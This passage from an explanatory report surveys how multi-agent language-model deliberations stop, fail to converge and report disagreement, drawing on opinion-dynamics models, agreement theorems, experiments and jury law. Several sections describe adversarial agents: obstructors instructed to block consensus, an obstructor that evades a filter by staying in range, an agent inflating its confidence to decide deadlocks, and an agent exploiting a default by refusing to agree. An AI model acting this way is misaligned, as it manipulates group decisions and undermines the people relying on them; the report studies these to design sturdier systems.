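The last row of the table shows the result of picking, in hindsight, the highest-scoring of the six drafts. Shrivastava concludes from its lead of 0.115 that a much better draft exists for each question and that the open problem is how to find it. But much of the lead may be noise. If six drafts are equally good and their scores vary at random, the highest score will be about 1.27 standard deviations above the average, so a standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the whole lead.

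The p-value for the first draft implies that scores for the same question varied by more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Some of the variation must be real, but one score per draft isn't enough to tell how much. Scoring the chosen drafts again with a different judge would show how much of the lead remains.

### Another round only for disputed scores

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system that tests AI agents and repeats only the disputed part of the review. The system first puts an agent through a conversation designed to provoke mistakes, which lasted 25 turns in the experiments. Three jurors then read the transcript and score the agent from 0 to 10 on five measures, including safety and task success. The jurors are model instances, one instructed to be rigorous, one lenient and one contrarian.

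If the highest and lowest scores for a measure differ by more than a threshold, the jurors read one another's reasoning and score that measure again. The other measures keep their first scores. With three jurors and five measures, the first round produces 15 scores, and another round on one disputed measure adds three. The transcript stays the same between rounds, unlike a draft under revision, which can get better or worse.

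The final score for each measure is the median of the jurors' scores. The system also reports a confidence value, which is 1 minus one tenth of the remaining difference between the highest and lowest scores. If the jurors end with 8, 8 and 3 on safety, the score is 8 and the confidence is 0.5. The system records a dissent if a juror's score is below the median by more than a second threshold. Scores of 3, 3 and 8 give the same confidence but no dissent, because the outlier is above the median. This is reasonable for a safety test, where missing a danger usually does more harm than missing a strength.

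The first threshold ignores the decision that depends on the score. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an agent needs 7 to pass. Scores of 6, 7 and 8 count as settled, although the jurors disagree about whether the agent passed. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 go to another round, although all the jurors agree that it failed. A designer could avoid both problems by also checking whether the scores fall on different sides of the pass mark.

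Agreement between the jurors never triggers another round, even though they normally run on the same model and may share its errors. Bousetouane adds a warning for scores that are unusually high and uniform across the measures, which catches some suspicious cases. Scores can vary widely with the model that runs the test. A customer-support agent running on GPT 5.5 scored 6.6 when Claude Opus 4.7 ran the test and 9.0 when the much smaller Gemma 4B did. The model running the test also writes the provoking messages, so differences between the jurors may not explain the whole gap. The reported experiments don't compare scores with and without the extra round, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

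### What the software returns at the limit

Software frameworks for building agents often have a built-in limit in addition to any exit the designer writes. LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, limits the number of "super-steps" in a run. Agents that run in parallel share one super-step, while agents that run in turn take one each. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, the JavaScript version allows 25 by default and raises an error if a run exceeds the limit.

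A drafter and a reviewer take two super-steps per round, so the default allows 12 drafts with reviews and a thirteenth draft that never reaches the reviewer. A debate whose agents all answer in parallel could run for about 25 rounds under the same setting. To know how many rounds the setting allows, the designer has to work out how many super-steps make a round.

LangChain's Python reference page, *GraphRecursionError*, describes the error as a way to prevent infinite loops. Its help page, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, lists a loop in the code as a common cause but notes that complex workflows can reach the limit naturally. It recommends checking the logic or raising the limit, and its example raises the limit to 1,000. In a review loop, the code may be working as intended while the reviewer keeps finding faults. A limit of 1,000 would then allow 500 drafts, each followed by a review.

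A designer can also have the loop return its latest draft. An older guide, LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, shows a workflow that checks how many steps remain and ends just before the limit. The caller then receives the last saved values instead of an error.

The error shows that the loop did not finish, but the caller doesn't receive the draft. The draft may still be recoverable if the designer has turned on checkpoints, which save the workflow's state after each super-step. Returning the last draft gives the caller the text but makes an unapproved draft look like an approved one, unless the designer also returns a status giving the reason for stopping.

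People may not notice the difference on their own. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures raised no error. The systems returned plausible but unusable responses, and someone had to inspect the output to find the failures.

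## Why some deliberations do not converge

When a deliberation runs out of rounds, its agents may have been close to agreement, or they may have disagreed about something that more discussion could not settle. Raising the round limit helps only in the first case. The table lists six causes of non-convergence, each with an invented example.

| Cause | Example | Could more rounds help? |
|---|---|---|
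| Coordination failure | Two agents would accept either of two meeting times, but each keeps switching to the other's choice | Yes, though a rule for breaking ties helps more |
| Stubborn agents | Each agent keeps returning to its first answer | Only until the positions settle |
| Missing evidence | One agent has read a test report that the others lack | Yes, if that agent passes on what the report contains; if no agent has the evidence, someone must go and find it |
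| Ambiguous question | One agent takes "effective" to mean better than no treatment, another takes it to mean better than the usual drug | Only to bring out the two readings; the person who asked must then choose |
| Conflicting values | The agents predict the same effects of a policy but rank those effects differently | Rarely, and the agents may just conform |
| Obstruction | One agent is trying to prevent agreement | No, unless the system limits that agent's influence |

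The votes alone rarely show why a deliberation did not converge. Three agents who answer A, B, B in every round may be stubborn, read the question differently or care about different consequences.

### Averaging and anchoring

Mathematical models of opinion show how disagreement can end or persist. In the DeGroot model, each agent replaces its opinion in every round with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, including its own. Suppose two agents give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and each gives equal weight to its own opinion and the other's. Both move to 0.6 after one exchange and stay there. If each agent instead gives its own current opinion 80% of the weight, they move to 0.78 and 0.42. The gap then shrinks by 40% per round and falls below 0.05 in round 5, so extra rounds help.

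Averaging does not always produce consensus. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey, gives the exact condition for it. If *W* is the table of weights, with one row per agent, some power of *W* must have a column without zeros. This means that after some number of rounds, at least one agent's first opinion must have influenced everybody's current one. Two agents who swap opinions every round do not meet this condition. If they start at 0.9 and 0.3, they trade those two values for as long as the system runs.

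The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes it as a mixture of the DeGroot average and a fixed opinion, which is traditionally the agent's first one. If both agents in the example put half the weight on their first opinion, their next opinions are

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

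The average of 0.75 and 0.45 is still 0.6, so every later round gives the same two numbers. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states the general result for groups with stubborn agents in which every agent can influence every other, directly or through others. The opinions approach a limit that depends only on the weights and the first opinions. In this example, each agent's limit is three quarters of its own first opinion plus one quarter of the other's.

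The next table applies two stopping rules to these cases. Opinions within 0.05 of each other count as equal. The stability rule requires two transitions in which no agent's opinion moves by more than 0.05.

| Behaviour | Opinions from round 0 | Agreement rule | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents average | 0.9 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.6 | Stops at round 1 | Stops at round 3 |
| Both agents keep half the weight on their first opinion | 0.9 and 0.3, then 0.75 and 0.45 | Runs to the limit | Stops at round 3 with a split |
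| One agent never moves, the other averages | 0.9 and 0.3, then 0.9 and 0.6, then 0.9 and 0.75 | Stops at round 4 | Stops at round 5 |
| Each agent adopts the other's opinion | 0.9 and 0.3, then 0.3 and 0.9 | Runs to the limit | Runs to the limit |

In the third row, the agents agree even though one is completely stubborn, because the other is not anchored to an opinion. In this model, disagreement lasts only if at least two agents are anchored to different opinions. In the fourth row, a stability test on group totals would stop the exchange, because the group always contains one 0.9 and one 0.3.

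Systems that record only answers can miss a lasting difference in beliefs. If agents answer yes above 0.5, the stubborn pair at 0.75 and 0.45 keep giving different answers. If the second agent had started at 0.4, they would have settled at 0.775 and 0.525. Both would then answer yes, and an agreement rule would stop the exchange while their beliefs were still 25 percentage points apart.

### A pull toward the model's own view

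In the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models, opinions always stay within the range of the initial opinions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models' opinions can move outside it. They arranged three copies of a model in a ring, where each copy read one neighbour's answer, and had them diagnose diseases from symptoms over five rounds of revision. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability that agents gave the right disease often rose above the highest starting value among them.

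To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu added a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps attracting the agent and may differ from the agent's first answer. They fitted the model to some runs and tested it on others. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in round-to-round changes, compared with about 5% for either classical model. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better than the classical models on average, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. None of the classical fits explained more than 13% of the variation, so the classical models are better for showing what can happen than for predicting a particular deliberation. The hidden anchor is less new than it seems, because *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* already allows the fixed opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model to differ from the agent's first opinion.

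Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in larger networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents discussing contested topics. Adding a term for an opinion that depends on the model and the topic reduced the error in estimating the group's average opinion by up to 88%. By contrast, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) concludes that the classical models describe its agents well. That study used a neutral topic to limit the influence of prior knowledge, which may explain the difference.

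A shared leaning can produce agreement that no argument supports. Suppose the agents at 0.9 and 0.3 put half their weight on the average of their current opinions and half on a common leaning of 0.2. Both move to 0.4 in round 1, then to 0.3 and 0.25, and eventually approach 0.2, which is below where either started. An agreement rule would stop at 0.4 while both agents were still moving. Copies of one model may therefore converge because they share a leaning, and agents built on different models may stay apart because their leanings differ. The extra rounds add no evidence in either case.

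### What the agreement theorems require

Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents cannot disagree about the probability of an event if three conditions hold. First, they start from a common prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. Second, they update by Bayes' rule. Third, their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

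Suppose Alice and Bob both start out thinking a claim is 50% likely. Alice sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true, which takes her to 80%. Bob sees independent evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false, which takes him to 33%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. The combined odds are 4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1, so both move to 67%. The DeGroot average would have been about 57%, because it averages their opinions instead of using Bayes' rule to combine the evidence behind them.

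If Bob had started at 20%, the same combined evidence would take him to 33% and Alice to 67%. They could then share every observation and still disagree. More rounds would not change this, because their disagreement comes from what they believed before they saw the evidence.

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long a conversation such agents would need. For two agents to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, a number of messages of the order of

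1/(δε²)

is enough. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages times a constant. For *N* agents the bound is of the order of *Nd*²/(δε²), where *d* is the largest number of steps that a message needs to get from one agent to another. Neither bound grows with the amount of evidence the agents hold. This surprised Aaronson, who had expected the length of the conversation to be the main obstacle to agreement. The bounds are upper limits, and many conversations would end much sooner, so they give no practical value for a round limit.

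Agreement of this kind can still leave evidence unused. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and discuss whether the two coins match. Each says 50%, so they agree immediately, although they would know the answer if they shared their results. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement brings accuracy under an extra condition, roughly that new evidence helps an agent less when it already has more evidence. The coin example violates this condition because seeing one coin helps only if you also know the other. An agent with evidence that the others lack should therefore state it, since repeating a probability for ten rounds may never reveal it.

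A common prior is hard to identify among language models. In a typical debate, all agents receive the same question and no private evidence. Bayesian agents with a common prior would then give identical probabilities at round 0 and have nothing to debate. When copies of one model disagree at round 0, they do so because of random sampling of the text or a difference in their prompts. Models from different companies have learned from different data and have no evident common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) lists both Aumann's and Aaronson's results among those that need a common prior, and proposes a framework that does not require one.

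A common prior would also remove ambiguity as a cause of disagreement because, as Aaronson points out, it would include shared probabilities for every way of reading an unclear sentence. Language models are not guaranteed to share such a prior, so two agents can read a question differently and defend answers that are each correct under their own reading until the system stops them. A single round in which each agent states how it reads the question could save many later rounds.

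It is just as doubtful that agents update as honest Bayesians. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies that it is 90%. If both are Bayesian with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because he learns from her statement everything her evidence implies. An agent that keeps half the weight on its first answer would predictably give a lower estimate. Language models may also fail to communicate the belief they hold. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how accurately four models put a numerical belief into words, and all four distorted it. Llama-4-Scout shifted beliefs downwards, the GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated mainly the negative ones.

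The theorems therefore don't guarantee that language models will converge. Convergence also isn't a sign that the models pooled their evidence as Aumann's agents would, since conformity or a shared leaning can also produce it.

### Failing to agree on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested coordination on a task where the answer did not matter. Each agent received a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, all the agents proposed a number with a reason, read one another's proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when at least two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A consensus was valid only if every agent held the same number and one of them had started with it.

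Across 600 runs in which every agent was cooperative, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, so the agents had usually failed to finish rather than settled on an invalid number. (The paper reports 25 runs for each configuration, but two models, three group sizes and two prompts would then make 300 runs, so the sample behind each rate is uncertain.)

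The wording of the prompt had a large effect. One version warned that some agents might be malicious. None were, but the suspicion apparently hindered agreement. Without the warning, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4% and the agents converged in half the time.

Part of the failure may come from the stopping rule. Even when all the agents hold the same number, the game times out if too few of them vote to stop. They vote on whether they have agreed on "a valid initial value", but the summary they receive covers the proposals of the previous round. Late in the game, an agent may be unable to check which numbers were there at the start, and may vote to continue for that reason. An ordinary agreement rule would avoid this problem because the system compares the numbers itself.

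Extra rounds do little to fix poor coordination. If two agents chose at random between two numbers, they would match in half of all rounds. Eight agents would all match in only one round out of 128, and they would have a 68% chance of never matching in 50 rounds. With a simple convention, such as adopting the lowest number from the previous round, all the agents agree after one exchange, whatever the size of the group.

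### Why exam questions are easier

In experiments on exam questions, by contrast, nearly all groups reached unanimity if they had enough rounds, most likely because an exam question gives the agents an answer to converge on. The three models that Wang and colleagues tested gave the same answer on 53% of MMLU-Pro questions before any exchange, although each question had ten options. When eight agents start with numbers from 0 to 50, there is about a 56% chance that no two numbers match, in which case an agent that wants to follow the majority has none to follow.

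Agents can argue for one exam answer over another, for example by pointing out a mistake in a calculation, but they have no such grounds for preferring 17 to 42 when the choice of number is arbitrary. A shared leaning toward one exam answer also helps agents converge, whether or not that answer is right.

The experiments also differ in group size and stopping rule. Most exam debates had three agents and the system checked their answers, while the number game had up to 16 agents who had to vote to stop. A fairer comparison would use the same agents, the same stopping rule and the same number of options per question, with some questions having a correct answer and others not. Until someone runs it, we can only infer how much each difference contributes.

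### Agents that obstruct

Berdoz and colleagues also added between one and four obstructing agents to groups of eight cooperative Qwen3-14B agents. Even one obstructor made agreement much rarer. The obstructors mostly kept the group from finishing, and seldom led it to an invalid number. This was partly because of the voting rule. With four obstructors, the group has 12 members and needs eight votes to stop, so if the obstructors never vote to stop, one hesitant cooperative agent can keep the game going.

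Computer scientists have studied this problem since around 1980 under the name Byzantine agreement. In a fully connected network with *B* obstructors, some procedure can guarantee agreement if there are at least 3*B* + 1 agents in total. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared this theory with the behaviour of 15 cooperative agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In theory, 15 cooperative agents can tolerate up to seven obstructors. The table shows how often all 15 ended with the same number, with ten trials per cell.

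| Round limit | No obstructors | Two obstructors | Six obstructors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| 30 | 90% | 20% | 0% |

More rounds may have helped when everyone cooperated, although ten trials are too few to be sure. More rounds made no difference against six obstructors. This result doesn't contradict the theory, which holds that a suitable procedure exists but guarantees nothing about agents that follow a prompt.

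Anand and Pappas then filtered what the agents read. Before each round, the system sorted the proposals and removed the *B* lowest and the *B* highest. Agreement rose to about 100% and stayed there even with more obstructors than the theory allows for. The obstructors were easy to filter out because they were instructed to push toward the extremes, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an obstructor proposing numbers within the normal range could escape the filter.

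The filter also helped groups without obstructors. When it removed the six highest and six lowest of 15 proposals, leaving only the middle three, these groups agreed in all ten trials, compared with six out of ten without the filter. All the agents then saw nearly the same few numbers, which probably served as a convention about which number to settle on. The filter added little in a network where agents saw only some of the others. It also needs answers that can be put in order, so it has no direct equivalent for multiple-choice options or written drafts.

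### When agreement is the failure

Agents may disagree on questions of value because they are doing what the designer asked. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) treats convergence on such questions as an error, since the purpose of consulting several perspectives is to learn where they differ. In Sela's system, three agents debate three policy options. Seven evaluators, each assigned a perspective such as security or simplicity, then read the debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings.

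Sela compared evaluators that all ran on Mistral-7B with evaluators that ran on seven different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. First-choice concentration is 14.3% if the seven votes split 3–2–2 and 100% if they are unanimous. On a question about child welfare, using different models lowered concentration from 70.9% to 46.1%, which means the leading option's average support fell from about 5.6 to 4.5 votes out of seven. On a question about housing, concentration fell from 46.0% to 22.9%, or from about 4.5 to 3.4 votes.

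The result shows that different models disagree more, but it is less clear that they disagree about values. Three of the seven evaluators had the same security perspective but still behaved considerably differently from model to model, so some of the disagreement must come from the models rather than their assigned perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its perspective, and it judged both sides faithful in only 55.2% of the expected value conflicts on child welfare and 44.8% on housing. The comparison also had only one single-model baseline, and another model might have produced more varied votes.

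The choice of models affected which policy won. With Mistral-7B alone, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12 and deregulation won 3, with 5 ties. Treating the winner as a recommendation therefore means relying heavily on the designer's choice of models.

Sela had earlier tried letting the evaluators react to one another. When they read summaries of all the other evaluators' critiques, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, usually one that no evaluator had originally supported. When each read only the critique from an opposing perspective, a single counter-argument often made it give up its position. When evaluators reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten test runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position unchanged or abandon it completely. The Friedkin–Johnsen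 model, in which agents move part of the way towards one another's positions and stop, describes them poorly. For such models, an extra round on a question of value is more likely to eliminate a perspective than to refine it.

Larger models can also agree without having deliberated well. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-14B agents debate as city-planning stakeholders and as politicians. The agents gave their positions on a five-point scale and debated until they agreed or had completed five rounds. People then read pairs of debates and chose the one with the better deliberation. Consensus matched their choice in 51% to 57% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

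Measures of the process did better. Pitre and colleagues scored whether agents revised their positions with good reasons, whether they responded to others, how evenly influence was spread and how gradually the group converged. The average of these scores matched readers' choices in 70% to 75% of comparisons. Some of that match came from the instructions, which had told readers to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, and the scores largely measure these same qualities. The finding about consensus is more informative because nothing in the instructions steered readers against consensus.

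The responsiveness and engagement scores are poorly suited to conflicts of value because they reward agents for changing their positions. An agent scores higher on responsiveness when it moves toward the rest of the group, and higher on engagement when it changes its position at all. A stakeholder who listens carefully, answers every objection and still disagrees scores zero on both. The prompts' instructions are in a similar tension, since agents must stay faithful to their roles and also work toward a shared position. When these agents fail to converge, they may be following the first instruction better than the second.

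If the agents still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator read the debate and chose the final position. On a question such as whether cities should ban building on the coast, the user then gets a single position even if the stakeholders' priorities differ as much as they did at the start.

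## The no-agreement verdict

When agents still disagree at the end of a deliberation, the designer can have a moderator choose one position or have the system report the disagreement in a no-agreement verdict. The verdict's value depends on what it contains besides the fact of disagreement, because a person told only that the agents disagreed has to work through the question from the beginning.

### What the verdict should contain

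Suppose three agents have to decide whether a buyer may cancel an order after a late delivery. In round 0 they answer yes, yes and no. The second agent changes its answer to no in round 1. No agent changes its answer after that, and a stability rule stops the exchange in round 3. The verdict could look like this.

| Entry | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Final positions and their support | Yes: one agent, because the buyer gave notice by email. No: two agents, because the contract requires written notice |
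| Changes | The second agent moved from yes to no in round 1 |
| Point in dispute | Whether an email counts as written notice |
| Reason for stopping | No position changed in two consecutive transitions |
| Evidence that would settle it | The annex that defines "written notice", which none of the agents had |

A program can fill in the votes, the changes and the reason for stopping from the log. A model has to read the exchange to fill in the other entries, and it may misstate the dispute. The system could show each agent the summary of its position and ask for corrections, which requires one more call per agent.

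The list of changes helps a reviewer decide how much weight the majority deserves. In the example, most agents first said yes. The new majority deserves more weight if the second agent changed its answer after noticing a clause in the contract than if it only repeated the third agent's answer, because a repeated answer adds little evidence.

To fill in the last entry, the system can ask each agent what finding would change its answer. If both sides name the annex, somebody can look it up, which may settle the question. If the agents accept the same facts and no finding would move any of them, they probably disagree about values or about what the question means. Agents may predict their own reactions badly, so once the evidence arrives, the system should run another round instead of assuming they will change their answers as they said.

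### "No agreement" and "limit reached"

The same vote can receive either label. In the example, by the stability rule, the agents had settled on different answers, so the label is "no agreement". With a limit of two rounds, the vote would also have been two to one, but the label would be "limit reached", because the first agent might have been about to give way. In that case, it may be better to run a few more rounds than to use a reviewer's time.

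Morandi's algorithm returns an aggregate answer whether its label is "consensus", "no consensus" or "capped", so a program that ignores the label will treat all three alike. Morandi recommends sending "no consensus" cases to a stronger model or a person, but he also describes a fallback in which the system adopts the most confident agent's answer. Under that fallback, an agent that always reports 99% confidence would decide every deadlock. A safer design would leave the answer field empty when there is no agreement and put the leading position in a separate field, so that a program that ignored the label would fail visibly before it acted on a disputed answer.

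Morandi suggests examining a random 1% of capped cases. That would have been far too few in his own MMLU run, where 99.5% of the questions were capped and 11 of the 191 usable answers were wrong. A 1% sample would have been about two questions, with an 89% chance that neither was among the errors.

Morandi also writes that "no consensus" outcomes cluster on harder questions and, on JudgeBench, on questions where preferences are evenly divided. The experiments hardly support this. He simulated the JudgeBench debates rather than running the test on real questions, and 38.2% of them ended in "no consensus" because he had assumed that 38% would not converge. On GSM8K, the system declared consensus on 98% of 200 questions, so at most four had any other outcome.

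### Four states of agreement and disagreement

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* proposes a method that compares the agents' written reasoning as well as their decisions. The system converts each agent's reasoning into an embedding and averages the similarity over all pairs of agents. The reasoning counts as similar if this average reaches a threshold, and the conclusions count as the same if the share of agents behind the most popular decision reaches a second threshold. The two results combine into four possible states, each with a default action.

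| Reasoning | Conclusions | Default action | Cases | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Accept the decision automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Same | Accept the decision and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Different | Different | Seek more context or run another round | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Send the case to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

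The third and fourth rows matter most because a stopping rule can use the difference between these two states to determine whether to continue. If agents describe a social media post in the same way but disagree about removing it, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, and more discussion is unlikely to help. If their descriptions also differ, the post may be ambiguous, and context such as the rest of the conversation could help them agree.

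Other rules can override these defaults. If a case has a high risk of harm or the law requires human review, it goes to a person regardless of how the deliberation ends. If the risk is low and review is expensive, the system accepts the leading decision even when the agents disagree.

The figures in the table come from a test on 600 items from a hate-speech collection, each judged by several people. Five copies of one model decided whether to keep or remove each item, with prompts that gave them different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. A split among the agents was a sign of a contested case, since people also disagreed more about those items. The difference in human disagreement between the two pairs of states was large (0.80 standard deviations).

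The test gives much less support to the choice between seeking context and sending the case to a person. Human disagreement averaged 0.751 in one state and 0.782 in the other. The measure covers only how much people disagreed, so even a larger gap would not show that they disagreed about values in one state and interpretation in the other. Researchers could find out by asking the annotators for their reasons.

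The embeddings are another weak point. Two agents may write almost the same analysis but differ on whether a post uses a slur or quotes it. The embeddings of their reasoning may be similar, and the system would then treat a plain misreading as a conflict of values.

The automatic acceptance in the first row also looks doubtful. When the agents agreed for similar reasons, human disagreement averaged 0.638, much closer to the averages for the two states of disagreement than to the 0.351 for agreement for different reasons. There were only 24 such cases, so the average is imprecise. Still, agents that reason alike provide fewer independent grounds for a conclusion, so a designer might reasonably check their agreement more often than agreement for different reasons.

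### A referral rule tested on relevance labels

*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refers a case to people only if its agents fail to agree. The agents decide whether a passage supports a known answer to a search query. Collections for testing search engines leave most passages unlabelled, so an engine gets no credit for finding a good passage that has no label.

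Two copies of Llama 3.3-70B begin with assigned stances, one that the passage is relevant and the other that it is not. In each round, both agents criticise the other's argument, quote evidence from the passage and give a new label. If the labels match, the system adopts that label and stops. If they still differ after two rounds, the case goes to human annotators with the agents' last arguments.

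The debate system referred 3.5% of 700 expert-labelled passages, or about 24. Its accuracy on the rest was 95.2%, the average of 98.4% on relevant passages and 91.9% on irrelevant ones. A majority vote of three crowd workers on every passage scored 93.8%. Another method, which refers a case when a single model's confidence is low, scored 82.1% with the same share of referrals. It had to refer half of all cases to score slightly higher than the debate system, at 96.3%.

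One copy of Llama working alone scored 73.9%, but this comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate. The single model had to answer only true or false, with no explanation, whereas the debaters had to quote evidence and justify their labels. A single agent with the debaters' instructions might have closed much of the gap. The referrals explain little of the gap, since removing 24 of 700 cases cannot raise accuracy by 21 points.

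Crowd workers who decided the referred cases scored 92.0% with the agents' arguments and 87.3% without them. They also agreed with one another more when they had the arguments, with a Fleiss kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.62 compared with 0.50. This is direct evidence for including the agents' reasons in the verdict.

Ban and colleagues then used the system on 116,622 passages. The first round left 12,182 in dispute, and the second round resolved two thirds of those. The remaining 4,056 went to people.

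To test the effect of further rounds, Ban and colleagues continued 651 cases to round 5 after the agents had agreed in round 1. The rate of false agreement fell from 5.0% in round 1 to 3.9% in round 2, then rose to 5.0% in round 3 and 5.1% in rounds 4 and 5. The researchers conclude that going beyond two rounds risks adding false agreement. The rise after round 2 amounts to only about seven cases, which is weak evidence of harm but also gives no reason to continue.

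These 651 cases also differ from the ones that would reach a third round in practice, because their agents had agreed immediately. A separate test included the disputed cases and had another model decide any that the debaters left unresolved. Accuracy was 90.0% with a limit of one round, 93.3% with two and 93.2% with three, so the second round was clearly worth running but the third was not. False agreement fell in round 2, which suggests that a confirming round would also help when agents agree immediately, but the system never runs one in those cases.

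### Hung juries and tied courts

Courts have long dealt with groups that cannot agree. When a jury in the United States cannot reach a verdict, known as a hung jury, the judge declares a mistrial and the prosecution may try the case again. According to the National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries*, 6% of 32,753 felony jury trials ended in a hung jury. Kalven and Zeisel reported an average of 5.5% in 1966. *How Much Justice Hangs in the Balance?* (Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman, 1999) found federal rates well below 5% and rejected the belief that hung juries are a widespread problem.

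These rates come from an unusual selection of cases. Jury trials made up only 2.7% of the felony cases in the National Center's profile, and more than two thirds of all cases ended in guilty pleas. The rates therefore don't indicate how often twelve people, or twelve agents, would disagree about an ordinary question.

Judges have to distinguish a lasting deadlock from an unfinished deliberation, much as an AI system has to distinguish "no agreement" from "limit reached". *Deadlocked Jury*, the Ninth Circuit's guidance for federal courts in the western United States, says that the judge should ask jurors whether further deliberation could overcome the deadlock. The most critical factor is the jury's own statement that it cannot reach a verdict. An AI system could ask its agents the same question. Their answers would need checking, for example by letting a sample of deadlocked deliberations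 continue and counting how many end in agreement.

A judge may also urge a deadlocked jury to continue. The Supreme Court approved such an instruction in *Allen v. United States* (1896), and lawyers still call it an Allen charge. The Ninth Circuit explains that the mildest versions remind jurors that a verdict is important and ask them to reconsider. Stronger versions may push jurors in the minority to give up their beliefs to reach unanimity. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Burl A. Sawyers* records increasing criticism from judges and commentators, and cites an earlier ruling that the charge is close to the limit of what a court should say in favour of agreement.

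Courts have tried to reduce this pressure. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction assures jurors that the judge does not mean to rush them or press them into agreeing. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Manning* summarises a 1996 ruling by the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, on what an Allen charge must contain. Among other things, the charge must tell both the majority and the minority to re-examine their positions and state that a jury has a right to fail to agree.

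A prompt that tells agents to reach a consensus works like an Allen charge repeated in every round. A designer could easily add two of the First Circuit's requirements to it, the advice to both sides and the right to fail to agree. Debating agents mostly converge on the initial majority's answer even when it is wrong, and these additions address that weakness. Researchers could test their effect by running the same questions with and without them and comparing how often agents abandon right answers.

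A tied appeal court differs from a hung jury because a lower court has already decided the case. When the justices of the United States Supreme Court divide equally, the lower court's decision stands, and the tie sets no precedent. In United States v. Texas (2016), a tie among eight justices left in place an order that blocked a federal immigration programme. An AI system works the same way if it keeps an existing answer or policy whenever its agents disagree about changing it.

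### One holdout can block agreement

Under a unanimity rule, a single agent can force a no-agreement verdict, and larger groups make this more likely. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of holding out for no good reason, at least one will do so in 14% of deliberations with three agents, 30% with seven and 46% with twelve. When Ban and colleagues used four agents instead of two, the share of cases referred rose from 3.5% to between 11% and 13%, and accuracy on the remaining cases did not improve.

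The designer can lower the threshold for agreement. If six of the seven agents are enough, a 5% holdout rate leaves only 4.4% of deliberations without agreement. But according to EBSCO, juries that could decide without unanimity deliberated less well, partly because jurors no longer had to consider dissenting opinions once they had a majority. A holdout may be the only member who has noticed a mistake. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues recall in *The Hung Jury* that the jury scholar Hans Zeisel considered hung juries both treasured and paradoxical.

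When six agents agree and one dissents, a system can report the split and use a separate rule to decide whether to act. This avoids both silencing the holdout and giving it a veto. The designer can use past cases with known answers to measure how often the majority was right in six-to-one splits, then allow action where that rate is high enough for the stakes. The dissenting reason stays in the record whether or not the system acts.

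### The default favours one side

Every no-agreement verdict leads to some default outcome, which can favor one side. If a disputed post stays online by default, an agent that wants to keep it can win by refusing to agree. If the post comes down until a person has reviewed it, an agent that wants it removed has the advantage. Similarly, when a tied vote on appeal leaves the lower court's ruling in place, whoever won in the lower court needs only half the votes.

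Every rule needs a default, even a majority vote, which needs one for ties. The designer can choose it by comparing the harm each possible default would do. Leaving a harmless post offline for an hour does little harm, but withholding a treatment for an hour may do a great deal. An agent that obstructs agreement also has less to gain if the default is temporary and has a deadline for review. To measure how much the default matters, the designer can reverse it in recorded deliberations and count how many outcomes change.

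Ban and colleagues' system reduces the problem by sending every unresolved case to people, so neither stance wins a deadlock automatically. This works only if there are enough people to decide the cases.

### Reviewers may have too much to do

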